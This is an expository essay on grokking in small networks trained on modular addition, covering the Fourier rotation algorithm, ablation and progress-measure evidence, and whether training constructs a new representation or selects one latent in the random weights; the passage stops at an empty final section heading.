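# Grokking of modular arithmetic: does a network construct a new representation or select a latent one?

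## Modular addition, grokking and the question of a new representation

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples perfectly, keeps getting almost everything else wrong for a long time, and then, with no new data, begins to get the rest right. Researchers have studied it most closely in small networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. The networks that succeed represent the numbers as points on circles and add by rotation, a method nobody programmed into them. Did training build that arrangement, or did it select and strengthen something that the random starting network already had?

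### The task and the training

The whole task is a finite table. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set $p$ to 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. They trained on a random 30 per cent of these, about 3,800, and tested on the rest.

Each number enters the network as a one-hot code, a list of $p$ entries that are all zero except for a 1 in the position for that number. The code identifies the number but carries no order, because any two codes are equally far apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 90. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo a prime $p$, which has the same table as addition modulo $p - 1$ once the symbols are renamed. A network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot tell the two tasks apart. So if a circular order later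 appears inside the network, it has to come from the table of sums, the architecture and training rule, the random initial weights, or some mixture of these.

A neural network is a long formula whose adjustable numbers are its weights. Before training, they are random draws (the initialization). The first weights turn each one-hot code into an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the symbol from then on. Later layers combine the two embeddings and produce a score, or logit, for each of the $p$ possible answers, and the highest score wins. A simple version is the two-layer network that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed. With one-hot inputs its formula is

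$$f(x,y) = \sum_{m} \xi_m \, \sigma(\theta_m[x] + \theta_m[y]).$$

Each neuron $m$ has two lists of $p$ weights, one for inputs and one, $\xi_m$, for answers. It adds its input weights for $x$ and $y$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the sum, and raises or lowers the score of each answer according to $\xi_m$.

The network is trained by gradient descent. A program measures the loss, a penalty that is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. It then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss and makes all those changes at once, repeating the process thousands of times using only the training pairs. Most of these experiments add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that reduce the loss keep enlarging it.

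### Grokking

Power and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, named the phenomenon grokking. Their main experiment used division rather than addition. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on half of all division equations modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

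That run is an extreme case, because Power and colleagues chose its settings, a million steps and no weight decay, to emphasise how late generalization can begin. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. Near the smallest workable training set, the delay grew steeply. When the task was combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 per cent. On some tables, such as the one for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks only memorized within the steps allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table to train on.

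The evidence on whether grokking requires weight decay is mixed. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments, but their headline run did not use it. Nanda and colleagues found that their own networks did not grok on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions). The two studies used different operations and networks, so their results do not strictly conflict. It seems safer to say that weight decay strongly aids grokking than that grokking requires it.

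A network can fit the training pairs without learning the rule it needs to answer the rest, partly because a network of this size can fit almost anything. When Power and colleagues scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations, the networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, including the scrambled equations.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy model to show how generalisation can depend on the arrangement of the embeddings. The model adds the embeddings of two numbers, and a decoder maps the sum to an answer. Suppose that 6 + 8 is a training example of ordinary addition and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings are at random positions, the sum for 5 and 9 is unrelated to the sum for 6 and 8, and the decoder's answer for 5 + 9 could be anything. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, the two sums are the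 same point, so a decoder that gives 14 for one pair gives 14 for the other. A flexible decoder can fit the training pairs without this structure, but it then has no basis for answering the unseen pair correctly. In a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on modular addition, accuracy after 1,000 steps was 100 per cent on training pairs and about 10 per cent on held-out pairs. After 20,000 steps it was 100 per cent on both, and by then a plot of the embeddings showed clear structure.

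Memorizing networks get some held-out pairs right. In the network of He and colleagues, the order of the inputs does not affect the output, so a network that has memorized 3 + 8 also answers 8 + 3 correctly. The memorizing network failed completely on pairs that were absent from the training set in both orders.

The delay, however, is separate from the formation of a representation. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden layers in which a new representation could form. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks, though it attributes the dramatic form of grokking on those tasks to representation learning. He and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the complete table, which had no held-out pairs on which to observe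 a delay, and the characteristic wave patterns still formed. A late jump in accuracy is therefore a reason to look inside the network, but not evidence that a new representation has formed.

### Waves in a list of weights

To look inside, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform. Take one neuron's weights for the $p$ possible inputs and plot them in order, from symbol 0 to symbol $p - 1$. A wave over these symbols has the form

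$$\alpha \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{p} + \phi\right),$$

where $j$ is the symbol. The frequency $k$ is the number of full cycles the wave makes across the $p$ symbols, the phase $\phi$ fixes where in its cycle the wave starts, and $\alpha$ is its magnitude. Because $k$ is a whole number, the wave joins up with itself: one step past the last symbol it is back at its height for symbol 0. This is what makes such waves a natural fit for clock arithmetic.

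The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of $p$ numbers, for odd $p$, as a constant plus one wave of each frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$. For $p = 113$ that makes 56 waves. Their 56 magnitudes and 56 phases, plus the constant, make 113 numbers, as many as in the original list, and the transform neither loses nor adds information.

A list of three will do as an example. The list (1, 0, 0) does not look much like a wave, but it equals

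$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cos(120^\circ \times j).$$

When $j = 0$, the cosine is 1 and the total is 1. When $j$ is 1 or 2, the cosine is −1/2 and the total is 0.

As He and colleagues point out, any random initial list of weights is also exactly a sum of such waves. An untrained neuron therefore almost certainly has a wave of frequency 14 with nonzero magnitude, so finding one is uninformative. In the networks of He and colleagues, training concentrates almost all of a neuron's magnitude in a single frequency, whereas a random list spreads it over all of them.

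### What counts as a representation

Machine learning researchers often use "representation" for any internal state of a network, and in that sense even an untrained network has many representations. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding thinks explanations of what networks do need a more demanding notion. Her paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria. A pattern of activity represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

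A system can carry information without using it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. An untrained network is rather like the pond. Its 113 random embeddings are all different, so an observer could tell which number was the input, but the network does nothing useful with the differences.

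Philosophers disagree about Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against including it because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The question about modular addition doesn't depend on this disagreement, so the working definition can omit the requirement. A representation is then an internal state that carries information about the input and that later stages use, so that removing it makes the answer wrong.

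The last clause supplies a test, called ablation, in which researchers disable the state and measure the effect on performance. A drop alone is fairly weak evidence because, as Millière and Buckner note, damage to one part of a distributed system disturbs the rest. It is more informative to compare the effect of removing the state with the effect of removing everything else. Nanda and colleagues did this with the final scores of their repeat networks, each of which relied on three or four frequencies. Performance fell below chance when they removed those frequencies and improved when they removed everything else.

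### Four senses of "already there"

By that definition, the random network does not represent positions on a circle. Its answers are no better than guesses, so removing part of the network cannot make them worse. This does not establish construction, the view that training produces a representation the initial network did not have. The rival view, selection, is that training picks out and strengthens something already present, which does not require that the untrained network could add.

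Technical papers describe grokking as both construction and selection, sometimes within one paper. Nanda and colleagues write that the network "learns a mechanism that generalizes", and also that grokking comes from the "gradual amplification of structured mechanisms encoded in the weights". "Amplification" suggests selection, provided that the structure was there from the start. According to He and colleagues, the frequencies inside each neuron compete, and their initial magnitudes and phases determine which one dominates.

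Philosophers care about the answer because Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued that nobody can learn a primitive concept, one not composed of other concepts. A network offers a way to examine this kind of claim because researchers can inspect all its starting weights, whereas they can't inspect the starting state of an infant's mind.

Much of the disagreement arguably comes from different readings of "already there at the start". At least four readings are worth distinguishing. This working division is not taken from the works cited.

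- *Expressible*: some setting of the weights would produce the representation. Whenever training succeeds this is trivially true, because the trained weights are such a setting and the architecture has not changed. It also predicts very little. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the point for this very task: that waves can represent modular addition does not imply that training must find them.
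- *A component*: the representation, or an ingredient of it, is one of the parts into which the random weights decompose. For single waves the Fourier transform guarantees this, so the bare claim is nearly empty. It gains content when the size or phase of a particular component at the start predicts what the network ends up using.
- *A working subnetwork*: delete some of the connections, leave every remaining weight at its random value, and what is left answers unseen pairs correctly. No theorem about waves guarantees this. It is a claim about what particular random networks contain, and experiments could refute it, although the search for the right deletions may itself be a kind of training.
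- *In use*: the untrained network already computes with the representation, so that removing it would make the answers worse. The starting accuracies count against this. The grokking run of He and colleagues, with $p = 23$, began at about 5 per cent on held-out pairs, where blind guessing gives a little over 4.

If a network contains a subnetwork that works, the full network can express the solution, because deleting a connection is the same as setting its weight to zero. The presence of a wave as a component of the weights implies much less than it may seem to. For example, the list (1, 0, 0) contains a wave but does not compute addition. A selectionist who points to waves in the random weights therefore still has to show that those particular waves affect what training produces. The untrained network's outputs, which a constructionist may cite, refute only the claim that the representation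 was already in use.

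## The Fourier algorithm that trained networks use

Nanda and colleagues recovered the rotation method from the weights of a trained transformer and call it the Fourier multiplication algorithm. It requires only school trigonometry. Its details matter for the dispute between construction and selection because any random list of weights already contains waves, and the algorithm shows what else a network needs to add numbers with them.

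### Adding by rotation

Each frequency $k$ defines an angular step $w = 2\pi k/p$, which places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. With $k = 1$, the numbers run round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock with $p$ hours. With $k = 2$, consecutive numbers are two places apart and the sequence goes round twice. Because $p$ is prime, every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ gives each number from 0 to $p-1$ its own point. Adding $p$ to a number adds a whole number of turns, so numbers with the same remainder modulo $p$ share a point.

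The embedding holds these coordinates, a cosine and a sine for each frequency the network uses. It does not hold the angle itself, so later layers cannot simply add two angles. They have to get the coordinates of the sum from the coordinates of the two parts, and the angle-addition identities do this:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

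Each term multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Weighted sums cannot produce such products, but the nonlinear parts of a network can. Squaring is the simplest case, since $(u+v)^2 = u^2 + 2uv + v^2$ contains the product $uv$. A transformer can also multiply through attention, which averages the information at the two input positions. The weights in that average depend on $a$ and $b$, so a wave in the weights multiplies a wave in the embeddings.

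The output layer then scores each candidate answer $c$ by a third identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For a given candidate, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants. The network can store them as output weights, and the score is then a weighted sum of two quantities it has already computed. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the remainder of $a+b$, and it is lower for every other candidate. The last step adds the scores from the different frequencies, each with some positive weight $A_k$:

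$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right)$$

### Five plus four, modulo seven

For example, if $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2 modulo 7. With $k = 1$, consecutive numbers are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart on the circle. This puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

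The network works with the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22. The second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43), or about 0.97, so the result is (−0.22, 0.97), the coordinates of 2.

The scores for all seven candidates, first for each frequency alone and then added with equal weights, are:

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
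|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the correct answer scores 1, and the next-highest candidates, its neighbours 1 and 3, score 0.62. At $k = 2$ the next-highest candidates are 5 and 6, and at $k = 3$ they are 0 and 4. Because these candidates differ at each frequency, only the correct answer has a high score in all three terms that the network adds.

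Every wrong answer scores exactly −1/2 because the horizontal coordinates of seven evenly spaced points on a circle add up to zero. Without the point at angle zero, whose coordinate is 1, the remaining six add up to −1. These six form mirror-image pairs with equal coordinates, and a wrong answer's score is the sum of one coordinate from each pair, or −1/2. The same argument works for any odd prime $p$. With all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies at equal weight, the correct answer scores $(p-1)/2$ and every other candidate scores −1/2.

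### Why one frequency is fragile

A single frequency always gives the correct answer the top score, for any prime $p$, but the margin can be small. At $p = 113$, the correct answer scores 1, and the closest wrong answers, one place away on a circle of 113 places, score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, about 0.9985. The margin is therefore about 0.0015. Using a different single frequency doesn't increase the margin; it only changes which wrong answers score closest. Nanda and colleagues give the example of frequency 14, for which these are the candidates 8 above and 8 below the correct answer.

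A second frequency separates most of these candidates from the correct answer. At frequency 35, those 8 places away score −0.99. Those 16 places away score 0.99 at frequency 14 and 0.96 at frequency 35, but well below zero at frequency 52. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in their main network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Direct calculation using all five with equal weights gives the correct answer a score of 5 and the best rival, 16 places away, about 2.6. The correct answer therefore leads by about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 at frequency 14 alone.

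The lead matters because the network converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so a lead of 4.6 makes one answer a hundred times as probable as another. To reach that lead, the network would need to multiply its scores by about 2 with the five frequencies, but by about 3,000 with one. Multiplying by 3,000 would take much larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that one-frequency networks occur only rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

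McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. Draw $m$ frequencies at random and give them equal weight. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer leads every rival by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $p = 113$, $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.4. The requirement grows with the logarithm of $p$, so squaring the modulus doubles it in this case. The number of frequencies that McCracken and colleagues counted in trained networks also closely fits a logarithmic curve as the modulus grows.

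### Reverse engineering a transformer

The fact that an algorithm would work is not evidence that a network uses it. Nanda and colleagues tested whether their single-layer $p = 113$ transformer uses this one. The transformer turns each number into an embedding of 128 entries. Four attention heads (separate units that each form their own average of the inputs) combine the two embeddings, then 512 neurons process the result, and the output layer scores the 113 candidate answers.

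The first evidence came from the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible size in the embeddings, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, the key frequencies listed above. The attention heads and neurons were also periodic. A network that had stored its training pairs as unrelated facts would be unlikely to show this regularity at every stage. But the regularity doesn't establish whether the network's answers depend on the waves.

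The next test looked for the angle-addition identities themselves. The map from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores turned out to depend almost entirely on ten combinations of neurons, one cosine and one sine for each key frequency. For the cosine at frequency 14, the combination came to

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Because the two coefficients, 44.6 and 43.6, are nearly equal, the expression is almost entirely a wave in $a+b$, of size 44.1, with a wave in $a-b$ of size only 0.5. If the coefficients had differed widely, the expression would have mixed the two waves substantially, and the network would have been computing something other than the sum. Over the ten combinations, a single wave in $a+b$ accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

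The key frequencies also appeared in individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products and squares of waves at one key frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activity, and the neuron's output weights contributed to that same frequency. This is evidence against the five frequencies appearing only as an average over neurons whose individual behaviour is more complicated. The other 79 neurons fit less well, and the analysis leaves them largely unexplained.

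The final scores are the hardest target to fit, because there are 113 for each of 12,769 pairs, or over 1.4 million. Nanda and colleagues fitted them with the score formula above, which has only five adjustable coefficients here, and it explained 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the loss on unseen pairs from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the unexplained 5 per cent was not improving the network's predictions on those pairs.

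All of this is still a description of patterns, and a good fit could in principle describe a by-product. The ablations address that worry.

- Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. So the key frequencies are not idle, and none of the five is a spare copy of the rest.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. If the network had also needed a stored table of answers, this would have destroyed it, because a table of unrelated facts spreads over all frequencies.
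- Removing the ten combinations of neurons raised the loss to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability produces a loss of only 4.73. Keeping those ten and removing the rest halved the loss. The information that the output layer uses therefore passes through these combinations and hardly anywhere else.

The percentages overstate the effect, since a loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ is already close to zero and the network answers every pair correctly. The contrast between the two directions of removal is the important result, and by the working definition of a representation, this network represents positions on five circles.

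*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied the same kind of ablation test to transformers that had grokked modular addition and modular subtraction. For addition, removing the frequencies outside the key set again had a negligible effect. For subtraction, every removal made performance worse, including the removal of what was left after subtracting all the waves. This difference shows that the method does not guarantee the result found for addition.

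Nanda and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random seeds. The resulting networks used the same algorithm with different frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. The complete table of sums does not favor any of these frequencies, because multiplying every symbol by the same nonzero number modulo $p$ keeps all the sums correct but turns each frequency into another. The choice must therefore come from something random, either the initial weights or the selection of training pairs.

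Other networks use variants of the algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned modular multiplication and scores candidate answers by the same sum of cosines. Its circles arrange the symbols in the renamed order that turns multiplication into addition. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), the network receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. Its attention layers carry the separate sines and cosines, and the layer after them carries their products. Some networks use a somewhat different method, known as "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles.

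The word "rotation" also describes the trained network only approximately. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, fed the public copy of the $p = 113$ network points between and around the 113 it had trained on. In the ideal algorithm, if $b$ stays fixed and the point for $a$ moves round a tiny circle, the output also moves round a tiny circle. In the trained network, the output moved round an ellipse, typically about twice as long as it was wide. It moved in the reverse direction at between 1 and 21 per cent of the sampled points, depending on the frequency. In an earlier copy of the network from the same training run, this distortion had practically no relation to the size of the correct answer's lead.

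These results do not contradict the ablations, since the network still solves all 12,769 pairs and its training did not depend on the in-between points. The results do suggest that the algorithm describes what the network does with 113 separate symbols, and that there is no reason to expect an underlying smooth rotation.

### A solution written by hand

A transformer has several parts that can multiply, which makes it hard to follow one number through it. A two-layer network is simpler. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) writes down the solution, without training, for a two-layer network whose neurons square their input.

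Give each neuron a frequency and three phases. Its weight for the first number $x$ is $\cos(wx + \varphi_1)$, its weight for the second number $y$ is $\cos(wy + \varphi_2)$, and its output weight for candidate $c$ is $\cos(wc + \varphi_3)$. Writing $A$ and $B$ for the two input angles with their phases, the neuron computes

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2A + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

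Of these five terms only $\cos(A+B)$ depends on the sum $x+y$. Multiplying it by the output weight produces two waves, one of which is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w(x+y-c) + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3\big).$$

This is the score that the algorithm needs, except that the phases shift its peak away from the correct answer. Gromov removes the shift by requiring that $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$, a condition known as phase alignment. The wanted wave then peaks at the correct sum in every neuron, so the contributions of all neurons add up. The other terms still depend on the phases, so they largely cancel if $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ vary randomly from neuron to neuron. With $N$ neurons, the sum of the wanted waves grows in proportion to $N$, while the sum of the other terms grows only roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. A wider network is therefore more accurate, even though its extra neurons only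 repeat the same frequencies with different phases.

Gromov then trained networks of this kind and measured $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3$ in each neuron. The values clustered sharply around zero, so training had found approximately the solution he had written by hand. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the handwritten solution for the same accuracy, because their phases cancelled better than random ones. They also grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, another counterexample to the claim that grokking requires weight decay.

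Squaring is convenient here but not required. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves a version for ReLU, a more common nonlinear function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With cosine weights whose phases are aligned but otherwise random, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the network gets wider. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a network trained on a larger task that includes modular addition, and the inputs to one of its neurons match Gromov's formula almost perfectly at frequency 11.

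The handwritten solution proves that the architecture can express the algorithm, which is the weakest of the four senses in which the algorithm could be "already there" at the start. It also shows that having the right waves is not enough, because the solution depends on how the waves in one list of weights line up with those in another. The Fourier transform does not guarantee this alignment. In a random network, a neuron's three phases at a given frequency are independent, so $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3$ is uniformly distributed, and the neuron's wave is as likely to peak at any given wrong answer as at the right one.

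### Neurons as noisy voters

Gromov's account relies on random phases and large numbers. He and colleagues give an exact result, which reveals a flaw in the method that the sketch above omits. Their network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the same phase $\phi$, and the alignment condition requires the output phase to be $2\phi$. In their trained network of 512 neurons, with $p = 23$, the measured phases closely matched this condition.

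For a neuron that squares its input, the contribution to the score of candidate $j$ is then proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(x-y)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(wj+2\phi) + \cos(w(x+y+j)+4\phi)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the wanted signal. The second is twice as large and does not depend on $x$ or $y$. The third depends on the inputs but peaks in the wrong place. He and colleagues therefore describe a neuron's output as a noisy, biased vote and the whole network's output as a majority vote.

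The bias is easy to see in the original form of the network. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so it always favours the same answers, and the inputs change only how strongly it does so. Take $5 + 4$ modulo 7 again, with $k = 1$. A neuron with phase zero favours the answer 0, and its strength is $(\cos 5w + \cos 4w)^2$, about 1.26. The neuron whose output wave peaks at 2, the correct answer, has a strength of 3.25, and one that peaks at 5 has a strength of 0.16. No single neuron computes the sum, but the correct answer gets the highest score because the neurons that favour it, or a nearby answer on the circle, respond most strongly.

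For the errors to cancel exactly, the neurons must be what He and colleagues call fully diversified. This means that every frequency has the same number $N$ of neurons, every neuron's contribution has the same overall size $a$, and the phases within each frequency are balanced around the circle. The second and third terms then sum to zero over the neurons of one frequency, leaving $N$ copies of the signal.

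One error survives. The factor $\cos^2(w(x-y)/2)$ does not contain the neuron's phase, so no balancing of phases can remove it. Multiplying it into the signal gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(x+y-j)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos(w(2x-j)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos(w(2y-j)).$$

The first wave peaks at the correct answer, but the other two peak at $2x$ and $2y$, the doubles of the two inputs. Adding up all the frequencies, by the same balancing argument that gave every rival −1/2 in the table above, turns each wave into a single spike on a flat background. This is Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues. The score of candidate $j$ is

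$$\frac{aN}{2}\left[-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(j = x+y) + \frac{p}{4}\,\mathbb{1}(j = 2x) + \frac{p}{4}\,\mathbb{1}(j = 2y)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds modulo $p$ and 0 if it does not. In He and colleagues' own example, 3 + 7 modulo 23, the correct answer 10 scores 10.5 in units of $aN/2$. The false peaks at 6 and 14 score 4.75 each, and everything else scores −1. The correct answer always leads the false peaks by $aNp/8$, and as the weights grow during training, $a$ grows and the lead with it. When $x$ and $y$ are equal, both false peaks fall on the correct answer and strengthen it.

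The proposition assumes squaring neurons and perfect balance, whereas the trained networks used ReLU and were only approximately balanced. Two experiments address these differences. In the first, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential, but fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level for 23 answers, with the identity or the cube. The identity and the cube are odd functions, meaning that reversing the sign of the input only reverses the sign of the output. ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value. When the phases are balanced, the identity half cancels across neurons, and the remaining half behaves much like a square. The result makes it unlikely that the trained network relies on a property of ReLU that the theory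 omits.

The second experiment used networks of 128 neurons with hand-set weights and weakened one ingredient at a time. The loss was 1.64 with only one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and $7 \times 10^{-15}$ with all eleven. Restricting the phases raised the loss more. When the neurons' phases were confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, even with all eleven frequencies and perfect alignment within each neuron. That is worse than the 3.14 a network would get by giving all 23 answers equal probability.

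These networks use all eleven available frequencies, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses five of 56. McCracken and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. Two-layer networks that work directly on one-hot codes spread their neurons over every frequency. Networks with a trainable embedding or more hidden layers use far fewer.

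## When the algorithm forms: evidence from progress measures

Nanda and colleagues applied their ablations to copies of the $p = 113$ transformer taken throughout training, as well as to the finished network. The results show when the network began to rely on waves. They call the resulting curves progress measures, a term from earlier work on a different task. A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly during training and starts to move before performance does.

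### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures start from the scores that the network gives to all 12,769 pairs, rewritten as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

To measure restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues set every wave to zero except a constant and the terms that make up $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies, then compute the loss from what remains. Restricted loss stays high until the remaining terms begin to be enough to produce the correct answers on their own.

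Excluded loss, by contrast, is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A memorized table of answers spreads over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones barely harms it, whereas the Fourier algorithm cannot work without them. Low excluded loss therefore means that the network fits the training pairs without the Fourier algorithm. If excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, the network's correct answers have come to depend on the key frequencies. The measure uses training pairs because a memorizing network already does badly on unseen pairs, where a further increase in loss would be hard to interpret.

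### Three phases

The main run lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single update computed from all of the roughly 3,800 training pairs. Nanda and colleagues divide the first 14,000 epochs into three phases.

| | Memorization (0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen pairs | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
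| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Sparsity of the weights over frequencies | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

At the end of memorization, the network fitted its training pairs without using the key frequencies. The ordinary loss curves showed no change for the next 8,000 epochs. Excluded loss rose during this period, which shows that the computation behind the training answers was changing while the answers stayed correct. The circuit, meaning the set of weights that carries out the Fourier algorithm, was largely in place by epoch 9,400, and the loss on unseen pairs collapsed only after that.

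Two further checks support this reading. Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies one at a time and found the same gradual shift. They also trained four more networks from different random seeds, and all four went through the same phases. All five networks finished memorizing around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied.

The slow change also counts against the explanation that grokking happens when weights drifting at random happen to reach a solution. In that case there would be no gradual progress toward the solution beforehand, but these networks showed such progress over thousands of epochs.

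### Why accuracy jumps last

The network could in a sense already add before its accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues found that, during training, the network was more accurate when they kept only the key frequencies in its output scores, because the other parts of the scores were causing errors.

Suppose the Fourier part of the scores gives the correct answer a lead of 3 over every other answer on every pair, while the remnants of memorization add random noise to each of the 113 scores on unseen pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs is then about 5 per cent if the noise has a standard deviation of 4, about 17 per cent at 2, about 66 per cent at 1, and over 99 per cent at 0.5. The noise shrinks steadily, but most of the rise in accuracy happens in a short stretch, because the network is right only when the correct answer scores higher than all 112 others.

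Nanda and colleagues think weight decay causes the noise to shrink even though the training pairs are already correct, but they present the full explanation as speculation. The training loss never reaches exactly zero, so larger scores always reduce it a little, while weight decay always shrinks the weights. The network settles where these two pressures balance. A memorized solution has to store something for every training pair, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The Fourier solution needs weights of about the same size however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, it achieves a given training loss with smaller weights, and every small shift towards it reduces the weight penalty without worsening the fit.

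As this account predicts, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. In a run without weight decay, the network memorized its training pairs and excluded loss never rose, which suggests the circuit did not form.

Changing the modulus also gave results that mostly fit. With $p = 53$, 30 per cent of the table is only about 840 pairs, which are easy to memorize, and the network generalized only when Nanda and colleagues made weight decay five times as strong. With $p = 401$, the same share is about 48,000 pairs, and the network generalized without a delay. The number of pairs can't explain the results alone, because a network trained on 10 per cent of the table at $p = 401$ had about 16,000 pairs, four times as many as the main run, yet it memorized them and never generalized. The share of the table seems to matter as well.

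Grokking can also occur without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues obtained it with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and Gromov's networks grokked with no regularization at all. The evidence supports only the claim that weight decay drives the change in this particular transformer.

### The problem of hindsight

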